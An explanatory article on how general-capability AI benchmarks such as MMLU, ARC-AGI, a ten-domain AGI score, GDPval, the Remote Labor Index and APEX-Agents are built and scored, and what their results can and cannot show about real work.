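# Measuring the practical performance of AI systems with general-capability benchmark suites: what the scores can and cannot establish

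## General-capability suites and the claims made from their scores

In artificial intelligence (AI), a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring a system's attempts. The tasks may be multiple-choice questions, programming problems or errands on a computer, and the score is usually the share the system gets right. A general-capability suite gathers many benchmarks or tasks to measure a system's ability across many fields. A composite index combines several benchmark scores into one number. Some publishers present their suites as measures of progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that matches people across most cognitive work. Definitions of AGI differ, and each suite's choice of tasks implies one.

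Buyers, forecasters and governments read these scores as a sign of how well a system will do real work. The EU's AI Act calls for risk assessments based on "appropriate technical tools and benchmarks", according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025). Whether a score justifies such use depends partly on construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the quality its makers name, such as reasoning, and partly on transfer, the degree to which the test's results hold in real use. A score can have one without the other. A suite might measure reasoning accurately and still be a poor guide to contract drafting, because drafting also takes patience with disorganized files. Or a score might correlate with success at contract drafting even though nobody can say what ability it reflects.

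### From exam questions to agent tasks

The claims made from benchmark scores were originally much smaller. DARPA, the American defence research agency, had for years funded ambitious projects that achieved little. In 1966, for example, a group of students got one summer to build a large part of a visual system. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) recounts how, in the late 1980s, the agency began funding work on narrow problems with public training data and testing the resulting programs on unseen data. MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits from 1998, is a typical later benchmark of this kind. The score is the share of digits a program identifies correctly, and current methods reach about 99.87%, which leaves almost no room for improvement.

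A single language model will attempt nearly any task a user can type, so researchers built benchmarks from exam-style questions and large collections of tasks. MMLU (2020) has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. BIG-bench (2022) combines more than 200 tasks from hundreds of contributors. AGIEval (2023) takes its questions from official tests such as the Chinese college entrance exam and the American law school admission test.

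Human exams were an obvious source for benchmarks, but an exam mark is informative about a person because people who can answer the questions can usually do much else. The same may not be true of machines. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, notes in its review of 2025 that Google's Gemini Deep Think reached a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, while the top model on a test of reading analogue clocks got 50.1% right, against 90.1% for humans. *Benchmarks as Microscopes* (2024) cites critics who say there is no strong evidence that general-capability benchmarks represent the capabilities they are meant to measure at all.

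The exam sets were retired because they became saturated, meaning that top systems scored too near the maximum for theanyone to tell them apart by their results. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and the answer key is wrong for 30 of them. Two systems that score 95% and 96% differ by ten questions, a third of the number with wrong answers in the key. By the time of the Stanford survey, leading systems met or exceeded the human baseline on MMLU. They had also gained 30 percentage points in one year on Humanity's Last Exam, which its makers had built to be hard for AI.

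Test makers have therefore moved to agent tasks, in which a system acts through software over many steps, but scores on these are also rising quickly. On OSWorld, a set of tasks on real operating systems, accuracy rose from roughly 12% to 66.3%, within six points of human performance. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests repairs to real software, the best result rose from about 60% of the human baseline in 2024 to nearly 100% in 2025. Readers comparing scores from different years should first check that the scores come from the same tasks.

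Current suites come in three kinds. Cognitive batteries, such as a ten-domain AGI score from 2025, are structured like human intelligence tests. Work samples, such as OpenAI's GDPval, use tasks from paid occupations and have people judge the output. Composite indices, such as the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, combine the results of separate benchmarks into one score.

### The steps from a score to a decision

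"This system scores 65, so it will do our work well" sounds like one inference, and it contains several. Michael Kane, a theorist of educational testing, argued that validity belongs to a particular reading and use of a score, and that anyone who proposes a use should write out the steps and find evidence for each. For an AI suite the steps run as follows:

1. Scoring: the grade reflects the quality of the attempt.
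2. Generalisation: the result would hold on similar tasks.
3. Explanation: some ability accounts for the result.
4. Extrapolation: the performance holds in real use.
5. Decision: performance at that level justifies what the buyer means to do.

*Validation of educational assessments* (Cook and Hatala, 2016) sets out four of these inferences for medical training and omits explanation. *Validity arguments for patient-reported outcomes* (Hawkins, Elsworth and colleagues, 2021) includes it, under the name of theory-based interpretation, because the questionnaire measures a theoretical quality. Kane did not insist on a set number of inferences; they "are intended as examples and not as a checklist", as quoted in *The interpretation-use argument*. Explanation belongs in the list here because buyers whose own work is not in the suite usually rely on it. They infer from the system's good performance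 on the suite that it has a more general ability, and from that ability that it will manage their own tasks.

A driving test shows how each step can fail on its own. The examiner may miss a candidate rolling through a stop sign and give a bad drive a good mark. Or the marking is accurate, but the route had no roundabout and little traffic, and the same candidate would have failed on the test centre's other routes. Another learner would pass on every route because his instructor drilled him on each junction, so his memory of the junctions explains the result better than driving skill does. A third candidate can drive, but she passes in daylight with a silent examiner and then drives in winter on icy roads at night with noisy children in the back, conditions the test didn't cover. Finally, a man's everyday driving is exactly as good as his test indicated, and an ambulance service hires him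 because he passed. The pass mark suits private motorists, but the service can tolerate far fewer mistakes.

Scoring rules in AI tests can reward worse answers over better ones. ImageNet, a photograph collection, was central to computer vision for years, and its contest gave full credit if the correct label was among a system's five guesses. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that a system could therefore get full marks for a picture of a miniature schnauzer by guessing "miniature schnauzer", a tiger, a pirate, a shovel and a fan. A system that guessed two other kinds of schnauzer, a terrier, a mailbox and a street sign would fail, even if the picture showed a dog in a street. With language models, the problem is often format. A model can solve a puzzle but lose the mark because it presents the answer in the wrong layout.

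Errors in answer keys are another problem, though it is uncertain how large. Stanford HAI gives rates of invalid questions from 2% on the mathematics part of MMLU to 42% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. However, the axis of the accompanying chart is labeled "Precision@50", which ordinarily means the share of the 50 most suspicious items that turn out to be bad. If that is the meaning here, 42% is not the error rate of GSM8K as a whole.

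Statistics has a ready theory for the step from these tasks to similar ones. Freiesleben and Zezulka write the benchmark result as an average error over the test data:

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{|D_e|}\sum_{(x_i,\,y_i)\in D_e} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

Here $f$ is the model, $D_e$ the test set, $x_i$ a task, $y_i$ its correct answer, and $\ell$ the rule that turns a mismatch into an error. A user wants to know the expected error $R(f) = \mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X), Y)]$ on fresh tasks from the same source. The average over $D_e$ is a good estimate of $R(f)$ if the test data are independent of the model, the tasks are independent draws from one population, and there are enough of them. Weaker conditions sometimes suffice. But when a suite mixes law questions, spreadsheets and puzzles, it is hard to name any population from which the tasks are random draws, and without one there is little assurance that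 the average is close to $R(f)$.

Scores can change even when a test is carefully reproduced. When Recht and colleagues rebuilt ImageNet by the original procedure, models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures, but their order stayed the same. Other image collections also produced large drops in score with stable rankings. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet supports claims about which model is better far more securely than claims about how good any of them is. For a buyer, the finding that one model is better than its rival may carry over to a new setting even when a score of 65 does not. But this evidence comes from image classification, where the alternative tests are similar to the original, so it doesn't establish that models will rank the same on a particular job as they do on a mixed suite.

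General-capability claims are most open to challenge when they are used to explain scores. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) uses a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, in which any set of observations fits many rules that agree so far but differ on the next case. Suppose a model does well on legal questions that come with the relevant text. Every scored item fits "general legal reasoning", "answering questions about supplied text" and "recognising patterns from familiar sources" equally well. These explanations imply different results when a client needs current law, a live search and a memo with citations, but more questions of the same sort may not show which is right. Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, adds another possible explanation, since a model can score well by remembering answers.

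Reynolds gives an example of how claims about real use can go wrong. Vendors of legal-research software advertised their tools as free of hallucination (invented content) because the tools looked up documents before answering. The vendors had inferred this from the design without measuring it, and a preregistered evaluation later found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries.

A good measurement can still lead to a bad decision. Cook and Hatala give the example of the blood test for prostate-specific antigen, which is highly reliable and strongly associated with prostate cancer. Doctors no longer widely recommend it for screening because levels are often high in men without cancer, testing leads to biopsies and anxiety, and treating the cancers it finds often does not help. They still use it to follow patients after diagnosis and treatment. An AI benchmark score can likewise be good evidence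 for one decision and useless for another, so a benchmark's validity can only be judged for a specific decision.

"A chain of reasoning is only as strong as its weakest link", Kane wrote. Reynolds adds that the links may not form a chain at all, and puts the point in symbols, where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are two inferences and $\mathrm{Warr}$ means that the evidence is sufficient for the stated use:

$$\mathrm{Warr}(C_1) \wedge \mathrm{Warr}(C_2) \not\Rightarrow \mathrm{Warr}(C_2 \circ C_1)$$

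Suppose a developer shows that a model answers legal questions about supplied text well, and a law firm separately shows that its lawyers produce sound memos when they check drafts from a product built on that model. Both findings can be correct, but the developer tested a bare model and the firm tested a product plus lawyers, so the firm's result does not depend on the benchmark. To join two findings, an analyst has to show that they match in object, population, conditions, outcome and period, or supply evidence that connects them despite the differences. Reynolds concedes that Kane's framework already accommodates these requirements. Meeting them is difficult in practice because developers and deployers (the organisations that put a system to real work) produce the evidence separately, and no single party sees the whole argument.

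### What benchmark papers document

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined how well benchmark makers attend to construct validity. The review started with 46,114 papers from the proceedings of six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, covering 2018 to 2024 for three of them and 2020 to 2024 for the others. A keyword search for "benchmark" together with "LLM" (large language model) or "language model" reduced these to 2,189. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, then screened titles and abstracts, which left 522 papers. On a sample of 50 that people had also sorted, the model identified 89% of the relevant ones. Twenty-nine expert reviewers read the 522 and kept 445, each of which presented a new benchmark or a substantial revision of an old one.

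One reviewer coded each paper against a long questionnaire on the quality under test, the tasks, the scoring and the claims. Of the papers, 78.2% defined the quality they tested, and 47.8% of those definitions concerned contested terms, such as harmlessness, that have no agreed meaning among researchers. *When high scores don't mean high intelligence*, an article for general readers by Bean, Hafner and colleagues, says that about half of the papers gave no clear definition. That is harsher than the count, because papers that defined a contested term still gave a definition.

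Benchmark makers relied entirely on convenience sampling, which means taking tasks from readily accessible datasets, in 12.3% of cases and partly in another 27.0%. (A later passage of the review gives 27.0% as the total.) Tasks borrowed this way may suit their original purpose better than the new one. For example, problems from an exam that forbids calculators use numbers that make hand arithmetic easy, so success on them would not predict success with larger numbers. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, so many published differences between systems could be due to chance.

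These percentages are less reliable than their decimal places suggest. Two reviewers independently coded a random subset of 46 papers, and they agreed 54% of the time on whether a paper defined its subject. The review's agreement statistic for a yes-or-no question is $2P - 1$, where $P$ is the share of matching answers. For this question it was 0.07, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and for the sampling method it was 0.12. The average over 30 questions was a moderate 0.52, and the review gives no agreement figure for the question about statistical tests. The reviewers agreed 93% of the time on whether a paper's claims stayed within its own definition, and they judged that the claims did so 435 times and did not 18 times. If these judgments are right, much of the overreach happens later, when other people quote the score.

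According to the main text, 31.2% of papers compared their results with a more realistic setting. The breakdown in the appendix is more informative about transfer. It shows 119 benchmarks that the reviewers judged to be realistic already, and only 23 papers that made an actual comparison, such as between answering medical exam questions and helping doctors in practice.

The review cannot show whether benchmark scores predict useful work, because Bean and colleagues read papers and did not study any system in use. A benchmark might rank systems correctly for some job despite a disputed definition and a convenience sample, or rank them wrongly despite immaculate documentation. The conference proceedings also leave out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, many of which buyers see.

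Bean and colleagues end with eight recommendations, which they try out on GSM8K. Most concern scoring, sampling and explanation. The call for justification partly addresses real use, but none of the eight covers how good a score must be before somebody acts on it.

| Recommendation | What it asks of benchmark makers | How GSM8K fares |
|---|---|---|
| Define the phenomenon | State what the test measures and what it leaves out | Clear on arithmetic word problems; does not separate reading from logic |
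| Measure only the phenomenon | Control for side demands such as answer format | Its makers gave their own model a calculator but did not build one into the test |
| Construct a representative dataset | Sample from the whole range of relevant tasks | Varied questions; reworded versions would help |
| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | Report what older material brings with it | No issue, since its makers wrote it from scratch |
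| Prepare for contamination | Check for leaks and hold some items back | No held-back items; models did markedly worse on similar new questions |
| Use statistical methods | Report uncertainty and justify the sample size | Several runs, with standard deviations |
| Conduct an error analysis | Study why systems fail | None in the original paper |
| Justify construct validity | Argue from the definition to the tasks and the claims | Compares itself with other maths sets; says little on logical reasoning at large |

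They consider GSM8K generally valid as a test of grade-school mathematics, but find it problematic to treat the same score as a measure of logical reasoning.

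## Suites modelled on human cognitive tests

Psychologists have spent more than a century developing tests of human mental abilities, and one way to measure a machine's progress toward AGI is to give it the same tests. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach to score AI systems from 0% to 100%. It defines AGI as having the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", which corresponds to a score of 100%.

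Hendrycks and colleagues took their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. The theory rests on factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of tests on which people's results rise and fall together. If people who know a lot of words also tend to know a lot of history, psychologists using this method attribute both to one underlying ability. General intelligence sits at the top of the theory's hierarchy, with broad abilities such as reasoning below it and narrow ones such as memory span at the bottom. Almost all the major clinical intelligence tests now follow the theory, explicitly or implicitly. Some psychologists dispute it even for humans, and Hendrycks and colleagues refer readers to the debate.

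### The ten-domain AGI score

The framework has ten domains, each worth 10 points.

| Domain | Examples of what it tests | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | School-exam science, history, common sense | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Finding typos in a document of several pages | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic up to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Pattern puzzles, planning a trip | 0 | 7 |
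| Working memory | Reversing a list, answering questions on a film just shown | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recalling a story two days later | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Listing uses for a pencil, not inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Rotating shapes, spotting the odd one out | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribing speech, repeating a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reaction time, copying text against the clock | 3 | 3 |
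| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

The framework is a set of task descriptions, most of them with a pass mark, and anyone can do the grading. Some tasks are clinical tests, such as the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which the test-taker has to work out an unstated sorting rule from being told "right" or "wrong", and then notice when the rule changes. A system earns one point if it makes fewer than 15 errors. For Raven's matrices, a set of pattern puzzles, the researchers keep two private sets, present each one both as pictures and in words, and convert the results into a percentile of the human population. A system needs to reach the 90th percentile for full marks. Other tasks come from American high-school exams or existing AI benchmarks. A system earns both arithmetic points if it scores more than 95% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and passes checks for memorised answers.

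Pass marks make the score coarse. A system earns the two points for visual reasoning only if it scores above 80% on each of five benchmarks, one of which tests reading analogue clocks. GPT-5 received zero for visual reasoning, but failing the clock benchmark alone would have been enough to produce that result, so the zero does not show that it was unable to reason about images at all.

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #64*, which announced the work, gave GPT-5's total as 58%, but the paper now gives 57%, which matches the sum of its domain scores. GPT-5 gained 30 points over GPT-4, 12 of them for visual, auditory and cross-modal tasks. The researchers scored GPT-4 as unable to process images or sound, so a good part of the increase reflects new kinds of input and output as well as any improvement in thinking.

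These scores are also old. In August 2026 Hendrycks and colleagues still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the project's website, so the 57% score is for a model that OpenAI has since replaced several times. When they published the paper, they thought a score of 100% was unlikely within a year.

### Whether a map of human abilities fits machines

The argument for using human tests is that humans are the only working example of general intelligence. A test maker who starts from the tasks AI systems are currently given could easily overlook an ability that every adult has, such as remembering last week. A theory of human abilities provides a list drawn up without AI in mind. Hendrycks and colleagues add that testing narrow abilities separately makes it harder for a strength in one area to hide a weakness in another.

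The list is useful as a checklist even without factor analysis. If a system can't recall on Wednesday what a user told it on Monday, that is true however human test scores correlate. But psychologists can also use an hour of puzzles to predict how someone will do on tests they haven't taken, because abilities tend to go together in people. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that for reasoning tests this correlation "does not necessarily hold for AI systems". They say they weight every domain equally for this reason, since they don't know which abilities matter most in a machine.

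The domain scores suggest that this concession was right. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and zero for storing new memories, a combination that would suggest brain damage in a person. GPT-4 scored 8 out of 10 for knowledge and zero for reasoning. Two models are too few to establish any pattern of correlation. A direct test would be to run factor analysis on the scores of many models instead of many people.

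Factor analysis can also find only abilities on which people differ, a limitation that matters more for testing machines than for testing people. Nearly everyone can keep track of which of two speakers in a conversation they are, so a test of this ability would show too little variation for factor analysis to detect, and the theory would never include it. A machine could lack the ability and still score 100% on a suite based on the theory.

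A test may also call on different processes in a person and a machine. One of the reading tasks is to count the letters in a word. A child who failed at this would probably have trouble reading. Language models, however, take in text as tokens, chunks that are often several letters long, and Hendrycks and colleagues attribute GPT-4's failure on letters to this. GPT-4 still earned two of the three points for reading comprehension, so the failure was a poor guide to its reading ability. The researchers acknowledge a similar mismatch for drawing, because a model computes an image directly, while a person usually needs tools to show a complicated one.

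The memory score is the hardest for a buyer to interpret. Hendrycks and colleagues require a fresh session for the memory tests and ban external tools, because otherwise a system could look back at its input. They call such workarounds "capability contortions". One is to feed a model all of a project's files at the start of each session, which they consider expensive and unworkable for tasks that build up over weeks. Another is to have the model search a database because it can't reliably recall facts.

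The ban makes sense for finding out what a model can do unaided, but a buyer doesn't have to use the model that way. Many competent office workers would also do badly without their notes and calendar. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch post for its September 2026 model, describes a feature that lets the model keep notes as a long session outgrows its input limit, and search the earlier parts. A zero for long-term memory doesn't predict whether notes like these are good enough for a three-month project, but it is a good reason for a buyer to test this.

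The total can hide this kind of gap. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a system could score 90% overall with a zero for memory storage and be badly impaired in practice, so they recommend publishing the scores for all ten domains. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes replacing the plain average of those scores.

### ARC-AGI and the efficiency of learning

A developer who knows what is on a test can train a system for it. In 2019 François Chollet, a computer scientist then at Google, designed a test to address this problem. He distinguished skill at a task from the efficiency with which a system acquires skill, and argued that intelligence is this efficiency. If two people play a card game equally well, one after a single evening and the other after ten years, a test of skill would give them the same score, though most people would call the first a quicker learner. With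 enough training data, a developer can produce a machine that plays almost any known game well but, like the second player, needs a lot of practice to do so.

Chollet's test, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of small puzzles on coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, before and after a transformation, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In an easy puzzle, the rule might be that every loose block falls to the bottom. The puzzles assume only basic ideas about things such as objects and shapes, and no two are the same. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people take about 30 seconds per puzzle on average. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, has the same format, but its rules have several steps and people need about five minutes per puzzle.

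Scores on ARC-AGI rose slowly for years and then very fast. The winner of the first public contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, and the best entry in 2024 solved 53.5%. Language models did poorly until developers trained them to reason at length before answering. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning contest score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24% in 2025 to 91.25% in December 2026. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.0% on ARC-AGI-2, so both are now saturated.

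Critics had doubted from early on that the grids measured anything general. In Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*, the computer scientist Ben Recht said of the test, "It's so specific and weird." José Hernández-Orallo, another computer scientist, said in the same article that the test might only measure how well models recognise images, since earlier language models could solve similar puzzles described in text. A system with enough computing power could also generate a huge number of candidate answers and pick the best fit. OpenAI's o3, whose results in late 2024 some researchers saw as a breakthrough, cost between about $30 and $3,000 per puzzle.

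The foundation found evidence that a model had been trained on ARC-style material. When it ran Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC-AGI-2, the prompt gave the grids as numbers and did not mention the test's name or its colours. The model's reasoning nevertheless referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which are the colours the test assigns to those numbers. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could prepare a model for the test without seeing any of the hidden puzzles, by having a model invent millions of similar ones, checking the solutions automatically and training on them. A high score would then reflect skill gained through training, which Chollet wanted to exclude.

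ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and has at most a handful of keys and a click. The player isn't told the rules or the goal. The game waits for each move, so reflexes don't matter. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. Of the 135 games, 110 are private and deliberately unlike the 25 public ones.

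A system's score depends on how many moves it needs compared with people. For each level it is

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

where $h$ is the human baseline and $a$ the number of moves the system took, with a cap slightly above full marks. If the baseline is 10 moves and the system takes 100, it gets 1%. Later levels count for more: in a five-level game the first is worth one fifteenth of the score and the last a third. So a system that finishes four levels in twice the human number of moves, and fails the fifth, gets about 17%. Somebody who read that as "solves 17% of the games" would badly underestimate it. Thinking is free, because only moves that affect the game count.

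Ten members of the public tried each ARC-AGI-3 game, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them finished it. "Humans can solve 100%" therefore means that each game has been beaten by somebody, and it is little evidence of how many games a typical player would finish. The Decoder reported that the human baseline at launch was the second-best of the ten players. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation dropped that baseline because it was so strict that one unlucky early choice could dominate a player's score. The baseline is now roughly the median among people who finished the level, so it excludes everyone who gave up.

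When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the leading models all scored below 1%. Less than six months later, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for Astra, obtained with different harnesses, the software around the model. The lower score came from the foundation's Standard harness, in which the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The higher score came from what the foundation calls a Provider Adapter, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. Across levels of reasoning effort, Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% with the Standard harness and at least 96.7% with the adapter. Memory, which Hendrycks and colleagues consider the most serious deficit, therefore accounted for much of the result here too, and general-purpose software largely fixed it for games of this length.

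With the adapter and at its highest effort setting, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots scores against cost because the foundation regards efficiency as part of intelligence. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of its 55 games, while the human players earned roughly $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished. By December a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had reached 100% with the adapter, according to Faisal. The winner of the foundation's own contest, which requires open-source systems that run offline, had reached 72.56% by then.

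### What the scores say about practical work

Hendrycks and colleagues state that their score, which deliberately leaves out professional know-how, does not directly predict automation. A top mark in the biology exam shows that a system knows what a very good high-school student knows. A laboratory manager would want that knowledge but wouldn't hire on it alone. Low scores are more useful. A system that fails the memory tests will need some way of storing new information, such as a balance-sheet format the accounts team has just agreed on, and a system with poor visual reasoning may struggle to navigate unfamiliar software.

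A model can score very low on ARC-AGI and still do commercially valuable work. In its launch paper, the foundation reported that the best models scored below 1% on the new games, and also that AI coding tools had found a large market. It explained that models could automate work where they had enough background knowledge and answers could be checked exactly, as is often the case in programming. Neither condition has much to do with learning an unfamiliar game in few moves.

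A high score is not much more informative about a particular job. In results published by OpenAI, Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8%, although part of the gap is because OpenAI ran Astra with a different harness. The score rose from 18.1% to 41.4% on AutomationBench, which OpenAI lists under professional work, from 65.7% to 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and only from 72.7% to 74.1% on DeepSWE, a programming test. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index hardly moved, from 60.9 to 61.2. A buyer who relied on the ARC-AGI-3 result alone would have been roughly right about the improvement in some kinds of work but would have greatly overestimated it in others.

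The foundation claims some predictive power for its series. ARC-AGI-1 detected the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024, before those models became widely useful for programming. This is some evidence that the series can give an early sign of a new kind of capability, but it is a single episode, and it doesn't predict how many errors a system will make in practical work such as processing invoices.

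### The "AGI era" claim

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Brockman believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. He was more guarded in other remarks. Siegler, in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes a report that Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", and Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here, experts disagree* quotes him as saying it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era".

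OpenAI's evidence included a video in which Astra formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game while also searching for food and booking a tennis court. The company said the model could lay out a circuit board and draft a tax return, and it published new results on the gaps between prime numbers. It also published long tables of benchmark scores, with the 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 displayed prominently. Demonstrations show that a system can do something at least once. The mathematics is an achievement few people could match, but exceptional ability in one field does not establish competence in most fields.

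The ARC-AGI-3 result supports the claim that, with suitable software, Astra learns unfamiliar rule-based games in fewer moves than a typical person who finishes them. ARC Prize called this a step change but wrote, "we are not claiming that it is AGI." Its definition of AGI requires a system to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, but its games test learning only in small worlds with fixed rules and definite endings.

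Scoring Astra on all ten domains could support the broader claim that it matches a well-educated adult in most mental abilities. OpenAI's tables cover reasoning, mathematics and the handling of very long inputs, but have no results for hearing or for remembering a user's instructions in a new session two days later. Astra may do well on these, but until somebody runs the tests, there is much less evidence for the broader claim than for the claim about games.

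The consultancy Forrester used a different definition in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. It applied criteria it had written down in August 2025, which require self-learning, collaboration and tool-building, and concluded that AGI was already here. Since Brockman didn't commit to a definition, no test result could have shown his "AGI era" remark to be wrong.

OpenAI's own definition concerns economic work. No cognitive battery can establish that a system meets it, because neither the ten domains nor the games include such work. GDPval, the company's collection of tasks from paid occupations, would come much closer, but OpenAI had published no GDPval result for Astra as of late October, according to an EconoTimes (2026) article on the model's two ARC-AGI-3 scores.

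## Suites built from samples of paid work

An employer can find out whether an applicant can draft a contract by asking for one, rather than inferring it from a measure of general ability. Suites built from samples of paid work test AI systems in the same way. But employers pay for an enormous variety of tasks and a suite can hold perhaps a thousand, so the score depends heavily on which tasks its makers choose.

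### How OpenAI chose the tasks in GDPval

OpenAI named GDPval after gross domestic product (GDP). Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, describe how they narrowed the American economy down to 1,320 tasks:

1. Industries. They took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP.
2. Occupations. In each sector they picked about five occupations with the highest total pay, provided the work was mostly digital. To check this, they had an OpenAI model sort each occupation's tasks into digital and non-digital, using O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. At least 60% had to be digital, with important and frequent tasks counting for more. The resulting 44 occupations earn about $3 trillion a year.
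3. Tasks. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, based on their own work. Each task consists of a request, often some reference files, and the finished product of a human professional. Reviewers then checked each task about five times.

Patwardhan and colleagues say that the tasks take a professional seven hours on average. The median in the full set is four hours, and a few very long tasks, including one of 605 hours, raise the mean.

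An expert from the same occupation graded each attempt. The expert received the request, the files and two or more unlabelled products, and ranked the products. The main result is the win-or-tie rate, the share of comparisons in which the expert finds the AI's work at least as good as the human's. Each comparison took over an hour. The published results cover a public subset of 220 tasks, five per occupation. The best model at launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, had a win-or-tie rate of 47.6%.

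Removing the labels did not fully hide the source of each piece of work, because the outputs of xAI's Grok occasionally included its name. The experts agreed with each other on only 71% of comparisons, so taste probably played a part. Claude did especially well on formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. A buyer who mainly needs correct invoices could reasonably prefer GPT-5 despite its lower score.

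A model with a win-or-tie rate of 47.6% may still have produced usable work in the other 52.4% of comparisons. When other experts reviewed tasks that GPT-5 had lost, they most often judged its work acceptable but weaker than the human's. They rated about 29% of the losses as bad or worse, including roughly 3% that would have been catastrophic in real use, such as a wrong diagnosis. In 23% of cases, they disagreed with the first grader and preferred the model's version.

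### Freelance projects and simulated offices

To build the Remote Labor Index (RLI), the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI bought work that freelancers had already sold to clients. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports that they paid an average of $41 per project, mostly to freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork. Each project includes a brief, the input files and the product the freelancer delivered. The freelancers supplied 550 projects, and the final set has 240, including a few dozen from other sources.

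Upwork sorts its jobs into 64 categories. Mazeika and colleagues excluded physical work, work that takes a long time to evaluate, such as search-engine optimisation, and work that a judge can't easily check in a web viewer, such as back-end programming. The final set covers 23 categories and includes a lot of design, animation, audio and architecture. Brand and Burnham (2026) give examples in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for the research group Epoch AI. One client wanted a 3D model and five animations of a set of earbuds, based on photographs. Another wanted "Singin' in the Rain" arranged for a particular list of instruments. Projects in the final set took the freelancers a mean of 28.9 hours and a median of 11.5.

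Three evaluators compare the AI's product with the freelancer's and decide whether it fulfils the brief at least as well and whether a "reasonable client" would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass by majority vote. When Mazeika and colleagues published the suite, the agent Manus had the highest automation rate, at 2.5%.

The evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but high agreement is easy to reach when nearly every project fails. Two judges who each passed 2.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time. The evaluators spent an average of 11 minutes per project, which is plenty to spot a corrupt file or a child-like drawing but may not be enough to judge work that is nearly professional. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the AI products become more complex.

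*APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026), from the expert marketplace Mercor, tests AI agents in simulated offices. To create these, teams of bankers, consultants and lawyers spent five to ten days on a fictional project, in roles such as partner and associate. The emails, spreadsheets and drafts they produced became the setting for the tests. The 33 settings contain an average of 166 files each, most of them irrelevant to any one task. The professionals then wrote 480 tasks. In one of the simpler ones, the agent has to find a share price in a valuation model and earnings per share in a separate financial statement, and reply with the ratio.

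An AI judge, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, checks each answer against a list of about four criteria, and an answer passes only if it meets all of them. In a test, the judge agreed with human experts on 98.5% of the criteria. The leaderboard reports pass@1, the share of tasks an agent solves in a single attempt. The highest pass@1 at launch was 24.0%, scored by Gemini 3 Flash, the same model that serves as the judge. GPT-5.2 solved 40.0% of the tasks at least once in eight attempts, but no model solved more than 13.4% of them on all eight attempts. The share solved on every attempt matters most to a buyer who can't check every answer.

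| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 1,320 (220 public) | 240 (10 public) | 480 (all public) |
| Source of tasks | Professionals, based on their own work | Finished freelance projects | Professionals, based on simulated projects |
| Typical product | Documents, spreadsheets, slides | 3D models, video, audio, graphics | A written answer |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours | 1.8 hours |
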